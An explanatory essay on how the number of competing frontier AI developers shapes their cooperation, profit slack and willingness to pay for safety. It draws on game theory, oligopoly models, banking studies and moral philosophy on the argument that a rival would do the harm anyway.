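# How the number of competing AI developers affects cooperation, room for choice and responsible conduct

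## The question and the game theory it needs

The number of firms in a market affects what buyers pay and how much care sellers take. Economists usually think more firms are better for buyers, because a seller who charges too much or lets quality slip loses customers to a rival, and a large group of rivals finds it hard to agree to stop competing. Governments enforce antitrust law largely for this reason. One would expect buyers to benefit in the same way from having more frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

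Leaders of these companies, however, say competition keeps them from being as careful as they would like. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of the signatories. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and called for pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up with. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours.

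In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape". They also argued against a future in which a handful of institutions hold most of AI's capability and take most of the gains. Having fewer developers might ease the competitive pressure, but it would make the concentration worse.

This testimony calls for some caution, because a company that would rather not pay for safety has good reason to blame its competitors. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their plea was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the leading companies. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) also notes that the leading AI startups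 could in theory slow their models at any time. The claim that "competition stops us" could therefore mean several things, which need to be distinguished.

### Cooperation, slack and willingness

Suppose a developer believes its new model needs three more months of testing before release. It might try to get its rivals to accept the same delay. Whether they would all keep to the deal is a question about cooperation, which here means firms holding to a course that is better for all of them than what each would choose alone.

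Suppose instead that no rival joins in. Whether the developer can still afford the delay depends on its slack, the cost a firm can choose to take on without being driven out of the market. Whether it will delay also depends on the willingness of the people in charge. Even with plenty of slack, they may decide against it, perhaps because they care more about revenue or because they expect a rival to release something just as risky next week.

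Cooperation, slack and willingness to act responsibly do not always go together. A monopolist has nobody to cooperate with and a good deal of slack, but may still be unwilling. A wheat farmer may be willing to do almost anything for the local river but have no money to do it. The steps in Amodei's plan also differ in what they require. The first, giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company, took only slack and willingness, and Anthropic committed to it alone. Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same. Common limits on the rate of AI progress require cooperation across the industry, and Amodei thinks some forms of that cooperation would need government support because of the legal obstacles. Adding a firm therefore may not move all three in the same direction.

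### A payoff table for two developers

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The *players* here are two AI developers. Each picks a *strategy*, which is either to be careful and test thoroughly before release, or to rush. A *payoff* is a number for how good the result is for a player, counting everything that player cares about. Each cell in the table below gives Firm 1's payoff and then Firm 2's, using illustrative numbers.

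| | Firm 2 is careful | Firm 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm 1 rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm 2 is careful, Firm 1 gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If Firm 2 rushes, Firm 1 gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Firm 1 therefore gets more by rushing whatever Firm 2 does, and the same is true for Firm 2. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both firms rushing is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

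If the two 4s are changed to 2s, a firm gets less from rushing past a careful rival than it does when both are careful. Game theorists call this new game a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Both firms rushing is still a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that switched to being careful on its own would drop from 1 to 0. But both firms being careful is now an equilibrium too, and each firm does better in it.

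The two games differ in how much trust can achieve. Let *p* be the probability that Firm 1 assigns to Firm 2 being careful. In the stag hunt, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so being careful is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is more than the 3*p* from being careful whatever the value of *p*. An inspector who could show each firm that the other was testing properly would therefore solve the stag hunt, but would not solve a prisoner's dilemma played only once unless somebody also changed the payoffs.

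Journalists have used the more pessimistic label, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The label may be right, but the executives' enthusiasm for slowing down together does not show which game they are in, because players in both games prefer the careful outcome to the joint rush and would say so. The games differ in what a developer does once it believes that the others have slowed down, and public endorsements give little evidence about that.

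### Safety as a collective action problem

AI researchers came to think this way some years before the executives did. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, built on earlier models of technology races. They described safety as a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Testing takes time and money, and sometimes the right decision is to drop a profitable product. If being first is worth a lot, a firm can improve its place in the race by taking less care, and its rivals then have reason to do the same. The firms end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

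Askell and colleagues used a table like the one above to identify five things that favour cooperation. A firm has more reason to be careful the more it trusts the other to be careful too, and the more it gains when both are (the 3). It also has more reason if it loses little by being careful alone (the 0), if it gains little by rushing alone (the 4), and if rushing together is bad for everyone (the 1). Ordinary institutions can change these payoffs. A fine or lawsuit for skipping tests, for instance, lowers the 4. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulators, courts and customers have kept them from racing to the bottom on safety by raising the minimum standard.

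They expected these forces to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and partly because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an *externality*. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A firm that pays only for harm to its customers will spend too little on preventing harm to others.

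The opposite case is a *public good*, a benefit that is open to everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, and that is not used up when someone uses it. A published method for catching deception in AI models is close to one. Every developer can use it, so each is tempted to let a rival do the research. Enjoying a benefit that others provide is called *free riding*.

Externalities largely explain why competition can be good for buyers and bad for safety at once. The table also describes a price war if "careful" means keeping prices high and "rush" means undercutting. In a price war, the firms lose and their customers gain. An agreement among the firms to avoid one would be *collusion*, cooperation among sellers at the expense of buyers, which antitrust law exists in part to prevent. A rush to release untested models has the same structure, but the two cases differ in who is harmed when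 the firms fail to cooperate, so cooperation is not good in itself.

The paper acknowledges that its framing has limits. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, but cites research in which latecomers often do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes and spend less on research. Without that advantage, the pressure to rush largely disappears. The paper also notes that firms can agree on a minimum safety standard and still compete on everything else.

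### A recent version with two players

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by three RAND researchers (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), applies it to two countries developing AI, though the same algebra would also work for firms. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In the model, exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

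The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates wins with a smaller probability, *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

Start with both at the baseline. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing, so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Against this it must set *c*. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

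(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game much like the stag hunt if the inequality runs the other way. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared risk costs each country 10, both accelerate. If it costs 30, staying slow together becomes an equilibrium.

A joint race remains an equilibrium even then. Once the other country has accelerated, a country loses 30 whatever it does, and accelerating gains it 16 with no further loss. This assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that future work might change. Suppose the second racer raised the loss to each country from 30 to 50. Joining the race would then add a loss of 20 for a gain of 16, and the slower country would do better to stay slow. With more than two racers, it clearly matters whether each extra one adds danger or only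 competes for the same prize, but the RAND model has only two players, and larger games are left for later work.

They do let the two countries choose repeatedly, so patience matters. A player's *discount factor*, written δ, is the value it puts on a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9 and one-year periods, a payoff of 100 counts as 90 today if it comes next year and 81 if it comes in two years. Repetition can support cooperation because a player that rushes today may face rushing rivals from then on, but this threat deters rushing only if δ is high enough.

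In the RAND model the race ends when AGI arrives, so the chance that it does not arrive in a given round plays a similar role. When that chance is close to 1, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both countries at the slower pace, provided that both do better in the meantime by going slowly than by racing. A belief that AGI is near weakens the threat. This is awkward for the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who want the option of slowing down precisely because leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research.

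### Counting the players

Markets range from *monopoly*, with a single seller, to *perfect competition*, with so many sellers of the same product that none can affect the price and none earns more than its costs. An *oligopoly* is between the two, with a few sellers that each affect the others. The payoff table describes an oligopoly because it assumes that each firm's choice makes a visible difference to the other.

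An industry's place on this scale depends on *n*, the number of firms that make their own decisions in the market or race in question, rather than on the number of company names. Several things make *n* hard to determine, most obviously differences in firm size. A market with four equal firms differs from one with a very large firm and three small rivals, though *n* is four in both.

The usual correction is the *Herfindahl index*, also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. One squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares. As ProMarket (2024) recounts, Albert Hirschman used the square root of this figure in 1945 to study patterns of trade, and Orris Herfindahl arrived at the index independently in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. The example in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* is a market with shares of 30, 30,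 20 and 20 percent:

30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with very many small firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives an *effective number* of firms, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Here it is 10,000 / 2,600, or about 3.8. If the shares were 70, 10, 10 and 10, the index would be 5,200 and the effective number only 1.9. American antitrust agencies generally treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Five equal firms score 2,000, so any market with five or fewer firms is above that threshold.

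The index describes how firms divide today's sales better than it shows which firms could change the outcome. In AI, much depends on the competitive fringe, the firms just behind the leaders, including those that let anyone download their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Such a firm may have little revenue, and so barely affect the index, while still limiting what the leaders can charge or withhold. The index can also overstate competition, because it counts two companies with the same large shareholder as separate firms, however closely their interests align.

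*n* can also differ between questions about the same industry. Two companies might have a realistic chance of being first to a new capability, while five compete to sell it. If one of the leaders refuses to release a dangerous product, the relevant number is larger still, because it includes every firm that could supply something similar a few months later.

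## Profit margins and a firm's room to bear the cost of safety

The number of competing developers, *n*, could affect safety through profit. More rivals usually mean lower prices and thinner margins, which leave each firm less money to spend on safety. Writers who make this argument tend to describe the two extremes, monopoly and perfect competition. The effect of having a handful of firms has to be calculated.

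### The argument and its authors

Two well-known versions appeared within weeks of each other in 2014. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagined a garment manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more. If he did, his prices would rise and "he would be outcompeted by his cheaper rivals and go bankrupt". Many of those rivals might also want to pay more but face the same constraint. Alexander argued more generally that when competition is intense enough, firms eventually give up anything they can trade for an advantage. They are less likely to sacrifice what customers notice, because they need customers. A coffee plantation cannot let its coffee taste bad, but if it finds a pesticide that raises the yield and sickens drinkers without their knowing, competition pushes it to spray.

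In *Zero to One*, a book that Fortune (2014) announced for that September, the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel advises founders to avoid competition. "You want to build a monopoly," he tells them in ISI's *The Competition Myth*, an essay on the website of the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, an American educational organisation. Part of his case is ethical. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he calls Google's motto "Don't be evil" partly branding, but also typical of a business "successful enough to take ethics seriously without jeopardizing its own existence". His argument is that success gives a firm room to act ethically, which leaves open whether the firm will choose to. Thiel also has reason to think well of monopolies, since he invests in companies that hope to become them.

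The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the extreme case in *Perfect Competition* (2019). He wrote that producers in a perfectly competitive market have "no slack or freedom", because they must follow exactly the strategy that pays best in the short term. In a worse case, which he called "super-perfect competition", firms cannot easily leave, so too many stay and the price falls below cost. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times, the airlines, where too many companies paid to enter because they hoped to earn profits later.

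Economists count a normal return on investors' money as a cost, so a firm with zero *economic profit* still pays its investors what they could earn elsewhere. A farmer who owns her land outright could accept less than that and spend the difference on protecting the river, but a company that depends on outside investors could not do so for long.

Zvi did not think most markets were like this, and *Imperfect Competition* (Zvi, 2019) explains why, mostly using groceries as examples. Products differ, shoppers know little about rival offers, people become loyal to a particular cheesemaker, and distance matters. He found identical packets of butter at $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three supermarkets a few blocks apart. All of this gives sellers some slack. A commenter, Brendan Long, objected that by treating monopoly profits as good, Zvi was treating bad things as good. Zvi replied that inefficiency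 is bad for buyers by default, but that it can also make possible kinds of value that a fully efficient market would wipe out. They disagreed partly because Long was thinking of the buyer, who pays for the slack, while Zvi was thinking of what the seller might do with it.

Another reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that the trap depends on assuming people are completely selfish, and that people who were only 95 percent selfish could escape it. That may be true if customers are unselfish enough to pay more for a decently made shirt, but if only the manufacturer is, he still has to match his rivals' price.

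### Profit as firms are added

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard model of markets between monopoly and perfect competition. In *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price adjusts so that all of their output sells. Suppose the price is *a* minus total output and each unit costs *c* to make, with *a* = 100 and *c* = 10, so that *a* − *c* = 90.

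Suppose a firm makes *q* units and its rivals together make *R*. The price is 100 − *R* − *q*, the margin on each unit is 90 − *R* − *q*, and the firm's profit is *q*(90 − *R* − *q*). This is largest when *q* is half of 90 − *R*. Making more would bring in extra sales but lower the price on everything the firm was selling already. If all *n* firms are alike, *R* equals (*n* − 1)*q*, and each firm produces

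*q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1)

Each firm's margin per unit equals the number of units it makes, so its profit is (*a* − *c*)²/(*n* + 1)². A monopolist makes 45 units at a margin of 45 and earns 2,025. With two firms, each makes 30 units at a margin of 30 and earns 900.

Now let one firm, and only that firm, take on an extra cost *s* per unit for safety. An AI company might, for example, run a second model to check every answer that the first one gives. The careful firm cuts its output, its rivals expand a little, and its output ends up at

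(*a* − *c* − *ns*)/(*n* + 1)

This reaches zero when *s* = (*a* − *c*)/*n*, and at that point the firm's rivals have driven it out. That limit equals the margin the other *n* − 1 firms would earn if the careful firm were absent.

| Number of firms | Price | Profit per firm | Extra unit cost at which a lone careful firm leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 2,025 | 90 |
| 2 | 40 | 900 | 45 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 506 | 30 |
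| 5 | 25 | 225 | 18 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 67 | 9 |

As *n* grows without limit, the last column approaches zero, which is Zvi's case. The first few added firms reduce slack the most. Going from two firms to three removes 15 units, while going from nine to ten removes only 1.

Some safety work, such as a round of outside testing before release, costs the same however much a firm sells. The most a firm can spend on it is its total profit (the profit column), which falls faster than the margin as firms are added. Each firm can spend up to 900 on testing when there are two firms, 506 when there are three and 67 when there are ten.

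A rule that puts the same cost on every firm reduces each firm's profit much less than if one firm bore that cost alone. When *s* = 9, a firm that bears it alone loses 36 percent of its profit in a market of two and 75 percent in a market of five, and in a market of ten it has to leave. If every firm bears it, each loses 19 percent of its profit, whatever *n* is. Buyers pay most of the cost in a crowded market, because all the sellers' costs have risen together. With ten firms, the rule raises the price by 8.2, whereas the price rises by only 0.8 when a lone careful firm leaves. So a crowded industry can bear a heavy safety cost as long as no firm is exempt. The drug industry, which Askell and colleagues gave as a case where regulation had prevented a race to the bottom, fits this pattern.

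### Where the number of firms comes from

The table takes *n* as given and leaves out fixed costs, which are very large in AI. Suppose each firm must also spend 400 to train a model before it can sell anything. Three firms then earn 106 each after training costs. A fourth firm would reduce each firm's earnings before training costs to 324, which would not cover the 400, so no fourth firm enters. Although each of the three sells at more than three times its unit cost, one of them could now bear an extra unit cost of only about 3.3 before it failed to cover its training costs, compared with 30 in the table.

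An industry can therefore have few firms because it is expensive to be in, and those firms may have little money to spare. If something other than cost keeps rivals out, such as a patent or a licence, the same number of firms could be rich.

### Three AI firms in a textbook

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel pressed Amodei on how AI companies would make money. Amodei answered with Cournot's model, asking Patel to imagine a textbook industry with a few firms, each earning high margins on the answers it sells. If three such firms act independently, he said, the market "doesn't equilibrate to perfect competition with zero margins". He expects three or perhaps four leading companies, as in cloud computing. An entrant might need $100 billion and a great deal of skill, and its arrival would reduce the profits that attracted it.

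Amodei was talking about profit, but if he is right, firms also have some room to pay for safety. However, the prediction that three firms will keep margins above zero rests on the assumption that they compete by choosing quantities. In 1883 another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, pointed out that firms often choose prices instead. Suppose two identical firms can each make any amount at a cost of 10 per unit. If one charges 40, the other can charge 39.99 and take every customer. The first then cuts its price to 39.98, and neither has reason to stop until the price reaches 10. Under *Bertrand competition*, two firms are enough to remove the whole margin, and a firm that is alone in adding a safety cost, however small, loses all its sales.

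*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a law review article by Goldstein and Salib (2026), applies Bertrand's reasoning to the making of ping pong balls. In its example, one factory could supply the whole world. If someone builds a second, the two must sell at the cost of making one more ball, and neither ever earns back what it cost to build. Such a market is a *natural monopoly*, one that a single firm can serve more cheaply than two. AI is similar in that training a model costs a lot and answering one more question costs little. But Goldstein and Salib point out that this result no longer holds once the first factory is running at full capacity.

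In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983), David Kreps and José Scheinkman model two firms that first pay for capacity and then compete on price. Suppose each can make at most 30 units, and at a price of 40 both sell everything they can make. A firm that cuts its price gains nothing, because it has no more units to sell, and a firm that raises its price loses more from lost sales than it gains on each unit it still sells. Firms that foresee this build exactly the capacity that Cournot's model predicts. The result depends on which customers the cheaper firm serves first. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (1986) that under other plausible assumptions about who is served first, competition tends to be fiercer than in Cournot's model.

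AI companies have to buy *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run models, in advance. Amodei told Patel that guessing how much to buy for the following year is a "hellish demand prediction problem". Because companies commit to capacity ahead of time, the Cournot model is a reasonable first guess when compute is scarce, but it fits less well when a company has overbought. A developer can also move chips from training to serving customers, so in a price war it can supply more than the chips it normally uses for sales would allow.

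### The firms just behind

Both models also leave out the competitive fringe, the firms just behind the leaders. Goldstein and Salib think this fringe is the biggest difference between AI and railways. They count only three or four companies at the frontier, but fringe firms regularly release models, many of them free, that would have led the field about six months earlier. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. With such competition, a leader can charge high prices only for tasks that no free model can do.

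Patel made the same point when he told Amodei that "your margin is limited by how good the alternative is." Suppose a rival's older model sells at its cost of 10, and the leader's newer model is worth 25 more to each customer. If the newer model also costs 10 to run, the leader can charge up to 35, so it can spend up to 25 per unit on safety and still keep its customers. This slack comes from the size of the lead, and it would be 25 whether there were two firms just behind or twenty. Delay reduces it directly, because a company that is six months ahead loses half its lead if it tests for an extra three months.

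Amodei answered that AI models differ more than rival cloud services do, in ways that matter to users. Claude, GPT and Gemini, for instance, are good at different sorts of coding and have different styles. Goldstein and Salib agree that some customers may happily pay for two models. A firm with such customers can raise its price a little without losing all of them.

It is uncertain how much AI developers will be able to spend on safety. As one possibility among many, Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 and keep about 1 percent as profit, roughly the margin of an American grocery store. Each company's $100 billion annual profit would pay for a great deal of safety research. But a check on every answer that added 2 percent to running costs would cost more than that profit, so a company could afford it only if the other three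 added it too.

### When the next model takes the margin

Patel's simpler objection was that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei replied with made-up round figures. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But in that same year the company spends $10 billion training its successor. As Amodei put it, "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." The company is $7 billion short for the year, and investors have to supply the difference.

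A company could put some of the $10 billion into safety if it could train a smaller successor and keep its customers. Patel thought it could not, because a company that skipped a generation would have perhaps two months of profit before its customers left for a better model. If so, the company must spend the $10 billion to stay in the market, and the high margin on today's model does little to fund safety. Amodei expects the problem to ease. Compute was growing about threefold a year, and since no economy can grow that fast, spending on each new model must eventually level off.

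Much of this spending only keeps a company level with its rivals. If three firms each spend $10 billion to hold their places, they could probably hold the same places at $5 billion each, leaving each with $5 billion for other uses. No firm can safely make the cut alone, so cooperation could free up money that no change in the number of developers would.

### What managers do with slack

The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", and Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested a similar idea in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003). During the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from investors who might buy the company and replace them. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared factories of firms in states with and without these laws. The protected managers paid higher wages, especially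 to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell.

Those laws shielded managers from investors but not from rival sellers. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied both kinds of pressure in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010). After the laws passed, firms' performance fell in industries with little competition and barely changed where competition was strong. Competition does seem to reduce managers' room for choice, as Alexander and Thiel thought. But the managers who had room mostly used it to avoid unpleasantness. This was not all waste, because it included paying higher wages, as Alexander's garment manufacturer wanted to do, but that is quite different from paying to protect strangers.

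Developers may also use their slack to move faster. Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared British industries between 1973 and 1994. They treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition and measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, in an inverted U. Their explanation is that competition gives evenly matched rivals a reason to pull ahead, but fierce competition leaves a firm that is far behind little to gain by catching up. The pattern may not hold everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found it again in British data but found a mildly negative relationship in American data.

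*Studies On Slack*, a later essay by Alexander on Slate Star Codex, illustrates the falling side of the curve. On an imaginary planet, an eye needs three separate mutations. Each means an animal must eat 1 percent more, and none helps until all three are present. Where competition for food is fierce, animals with one or two of the mutations die out before any has the third. Fierce competition would likewise hinder safety research that is useful only when it is complete, but it would also hinder risky new ways of making models more capable.

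Goldstein and Salib argue that the current AI market, with about four leaders and many firms close behind, may be near the "sweet spot" of concentration that produces the most innovation. They credit the idea of a sweet spot to Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of growth, but in that model more competition simply weakens the reward for innovating. The idea that innovation peaks at a middle level of competition comes from the 2005 paper. A market structure that maximises innovation is close to the worst one available for anyone who wants developers to go more slowly.

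### Evidence from banking

Economists have studied how protected profits affect care most closely in banking, where governments have long limited competition partly for the sake of safety. Deposit insurance gives bank owners a reason to gamble, because they keep the gains from risky loans while the insurer repays depositors if the bank collapses. Suppose a cautious strategy earns 10 for certain, while a risky one earns 30 half the time and ruins the bank otherwise. The gamble earns 15 on average, 5 more than the cautious strategy. But a ruined bank also loses its *charter value*, the value of being able to stay in business. If that is more than 10, an even chance of losing it outweighs the extra 5, and the owners choose caution.

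Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks had become riskier because new competition had eroded their charter values, meaning the future profits they would lose if they failed. Among large bank holding companies, those with more market power, measured by how far the market value of their assets exceeded book value, held more capital against losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. This mechanism depends on owners losing heavily when their firm fails. An AI developer whose model harms outsiders may stay in business, in which case its future profits give it no reason to be careful unless courts, regulators or customers would take them away.

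John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, showed that the conclusion can be reversed, using a model in which adding banks makes each one safer. Banks also compete to lend, and when there are few of them, they charge borrowers more. A business with heavy interest payments has reason to take bigger risks, so more of the banks' loans go bad. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010) combined the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* Lower interest rates mean fewer defaults, but also less income from good loans to cover the bad ones. Adding banks to a concentrated market can therefore make failure less likely at first and then, as margins become very thin, more likely.

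Studies have found evidence for both sides. Boyd, De Nicolò and Abu Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, studied about 2,500 American banks and a large international sample, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used the dates on which American states let in one another's banks, which makes it easier to tell cause from effect. They found that stronger competition lowered profits and charter values and made banks considerably riskier, much as Keeley had argued. Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?*, pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of competition on stability was close to zero, and that results varied with how each study measured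 competition and stability.

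## Whether a firm will refuse when a rival would do it anyway

A firm that can afford to turn down harmful business may still take it because it expects a rival to take it otherwise. The *replacement argument* is that refusing to do harm is pointless because someone else will do it anyway. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, used it in October 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him alongside Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who concealed huge losses at the energy company Enron and went to prison for it. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

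Johnson was talking about what a refusal would achieve, and Fastow was also talking about blame. The number of firms, *n*, directly affects what a refusal would achieve, but whether it affects blame is a question of moral philosophy.

### How much one refusal prevents

Suppose a government wants software for tracking dissidents, and *n* firms could write it. The government asks one of them. If that firm refuses, each of the other *n* − 1 would accept with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The refusal stops the project only if all the others refuse too, which has probability

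(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

The middle columns of the table give this probability for two values of *q*. The last column is for a different situation, an ordinary market with many buyers.

| Number of firms | Chance that a refusal stops the project, *q* = 0.2 | Chance that a refusal stops the project, *q* = 0.5 | Share of a firm's withdrawn sales that rivals do not replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
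| 2 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 64% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 41% | 6% | 20% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.2% | 10% |

Suppose the firm would earn 10 from the project and values stopping it at 100. With *q* = 0.5 and four firms, refusing is worth 100 × 0.125 = 12.5, so the firm refuses. With five firms, refusing is worth 6.25, so the firm accepts even though its values haven't changed.

The last column comes from the Cournot model. In the earlier example, three firms make 22.5 units each. If one stops selling because the product is harmful, the other two expand to 30 each, replacing 15 of the 22.5 units, and total sales fall by 7.5. In general, rivals leave 1/*n* of the withdrawn sales unreplaced, because selling more would lower the price they get. A firm that leaves a market with ten sellers therefore prevents a tenth of the harm its sales were doing, whereas a firm that refuses a single contract may prevent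 almost none.

Both calculations depend on what rivals would do, which people who use the argument often assert without evidence. The formula treats each rival's decision as independent, but rivals share laws, customers and professional norms. If there is an even chance that all of them would accept or that none would, a refusal works half the time, however many rivals there are. A public refusal may also change *q* by embarrassing the others or giving a regulator a reason to act. A replacement may also arrive later or do the job less well, which can matter a good deal if the harm is urgent.

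Sometimes the replacement would be worse. Johnson added that other suppliers would have fewer scruples than Britain. Suppose the firm's software would do 100 units of harm and a replacement's would do 120. With five firms and *q* = 0.5, refusing raises the expected harm from 100 to 0.9375 × 120, or 112.5. AI developers have used this version of the argument about themselves. It needs more evidence than the simple version, because the firm must be right about its rivals' conduct as well as its own.

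### Whether being replaceable removes the blame

Philosophers, including some who judge acts by their consequences, have mostly resisted the argument that doing something is not wrong if refusing would change nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, each shot being enough to kill. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By that standard, five firms that would each have written the tracking software cannot all be excused on the grounds that another firm would have written it.

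Bernard Williams objected to judging a refusal only by its consequences. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) he described George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would tell him to take it. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as distinct from what others do.

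In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the replacement argument. He discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's view that lies may come into the world, but not through him, and worried that refusing on such grounds can put a person's moral purity ahead of the people affected. But Glover also thought that people who use the argument tend to overlook side effects, such as the example they set.

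A *consequentialist*, who judges acts by their results, sees no value in a refusal that prevents nothing, so adding rivals weakens the case for refusing. A *deontologist* believes some acts are wrong in themselves, however many rivals would do them. The effect of adding firms on actual conduct therefore depends partly on how many people reason in each way, which experimenters have tried to measure.

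### Mice, money and other people's choices

The best-known experiment is Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), which offered people in Bonn money in return for the death of a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, so the experiment saved many of them, but participants learned this only afterwards. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 percent of 124 people deciding alone were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. A second group of 72 traded in pairs. Each seller was given charge of a mouse, which died if the pair agreed on how to split €20. In this group, 72 percent of sellers gave up the mouse for €10 or less. In a third group, where seven buyers and nine sellers traded in one market, 76 percent did.

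The largest difference in the experiment was between deciding alone and trading. The announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), gave the main result as "markets reduce moral concerns". Going from one seller to nine, the closest the experiment came to varying *n*, added only four percentage points. Prices also fell over time in the larger market. Falk and Szech took this as a further sign of moral decline, though prices tend to fall in any market with more sellers than buyers.

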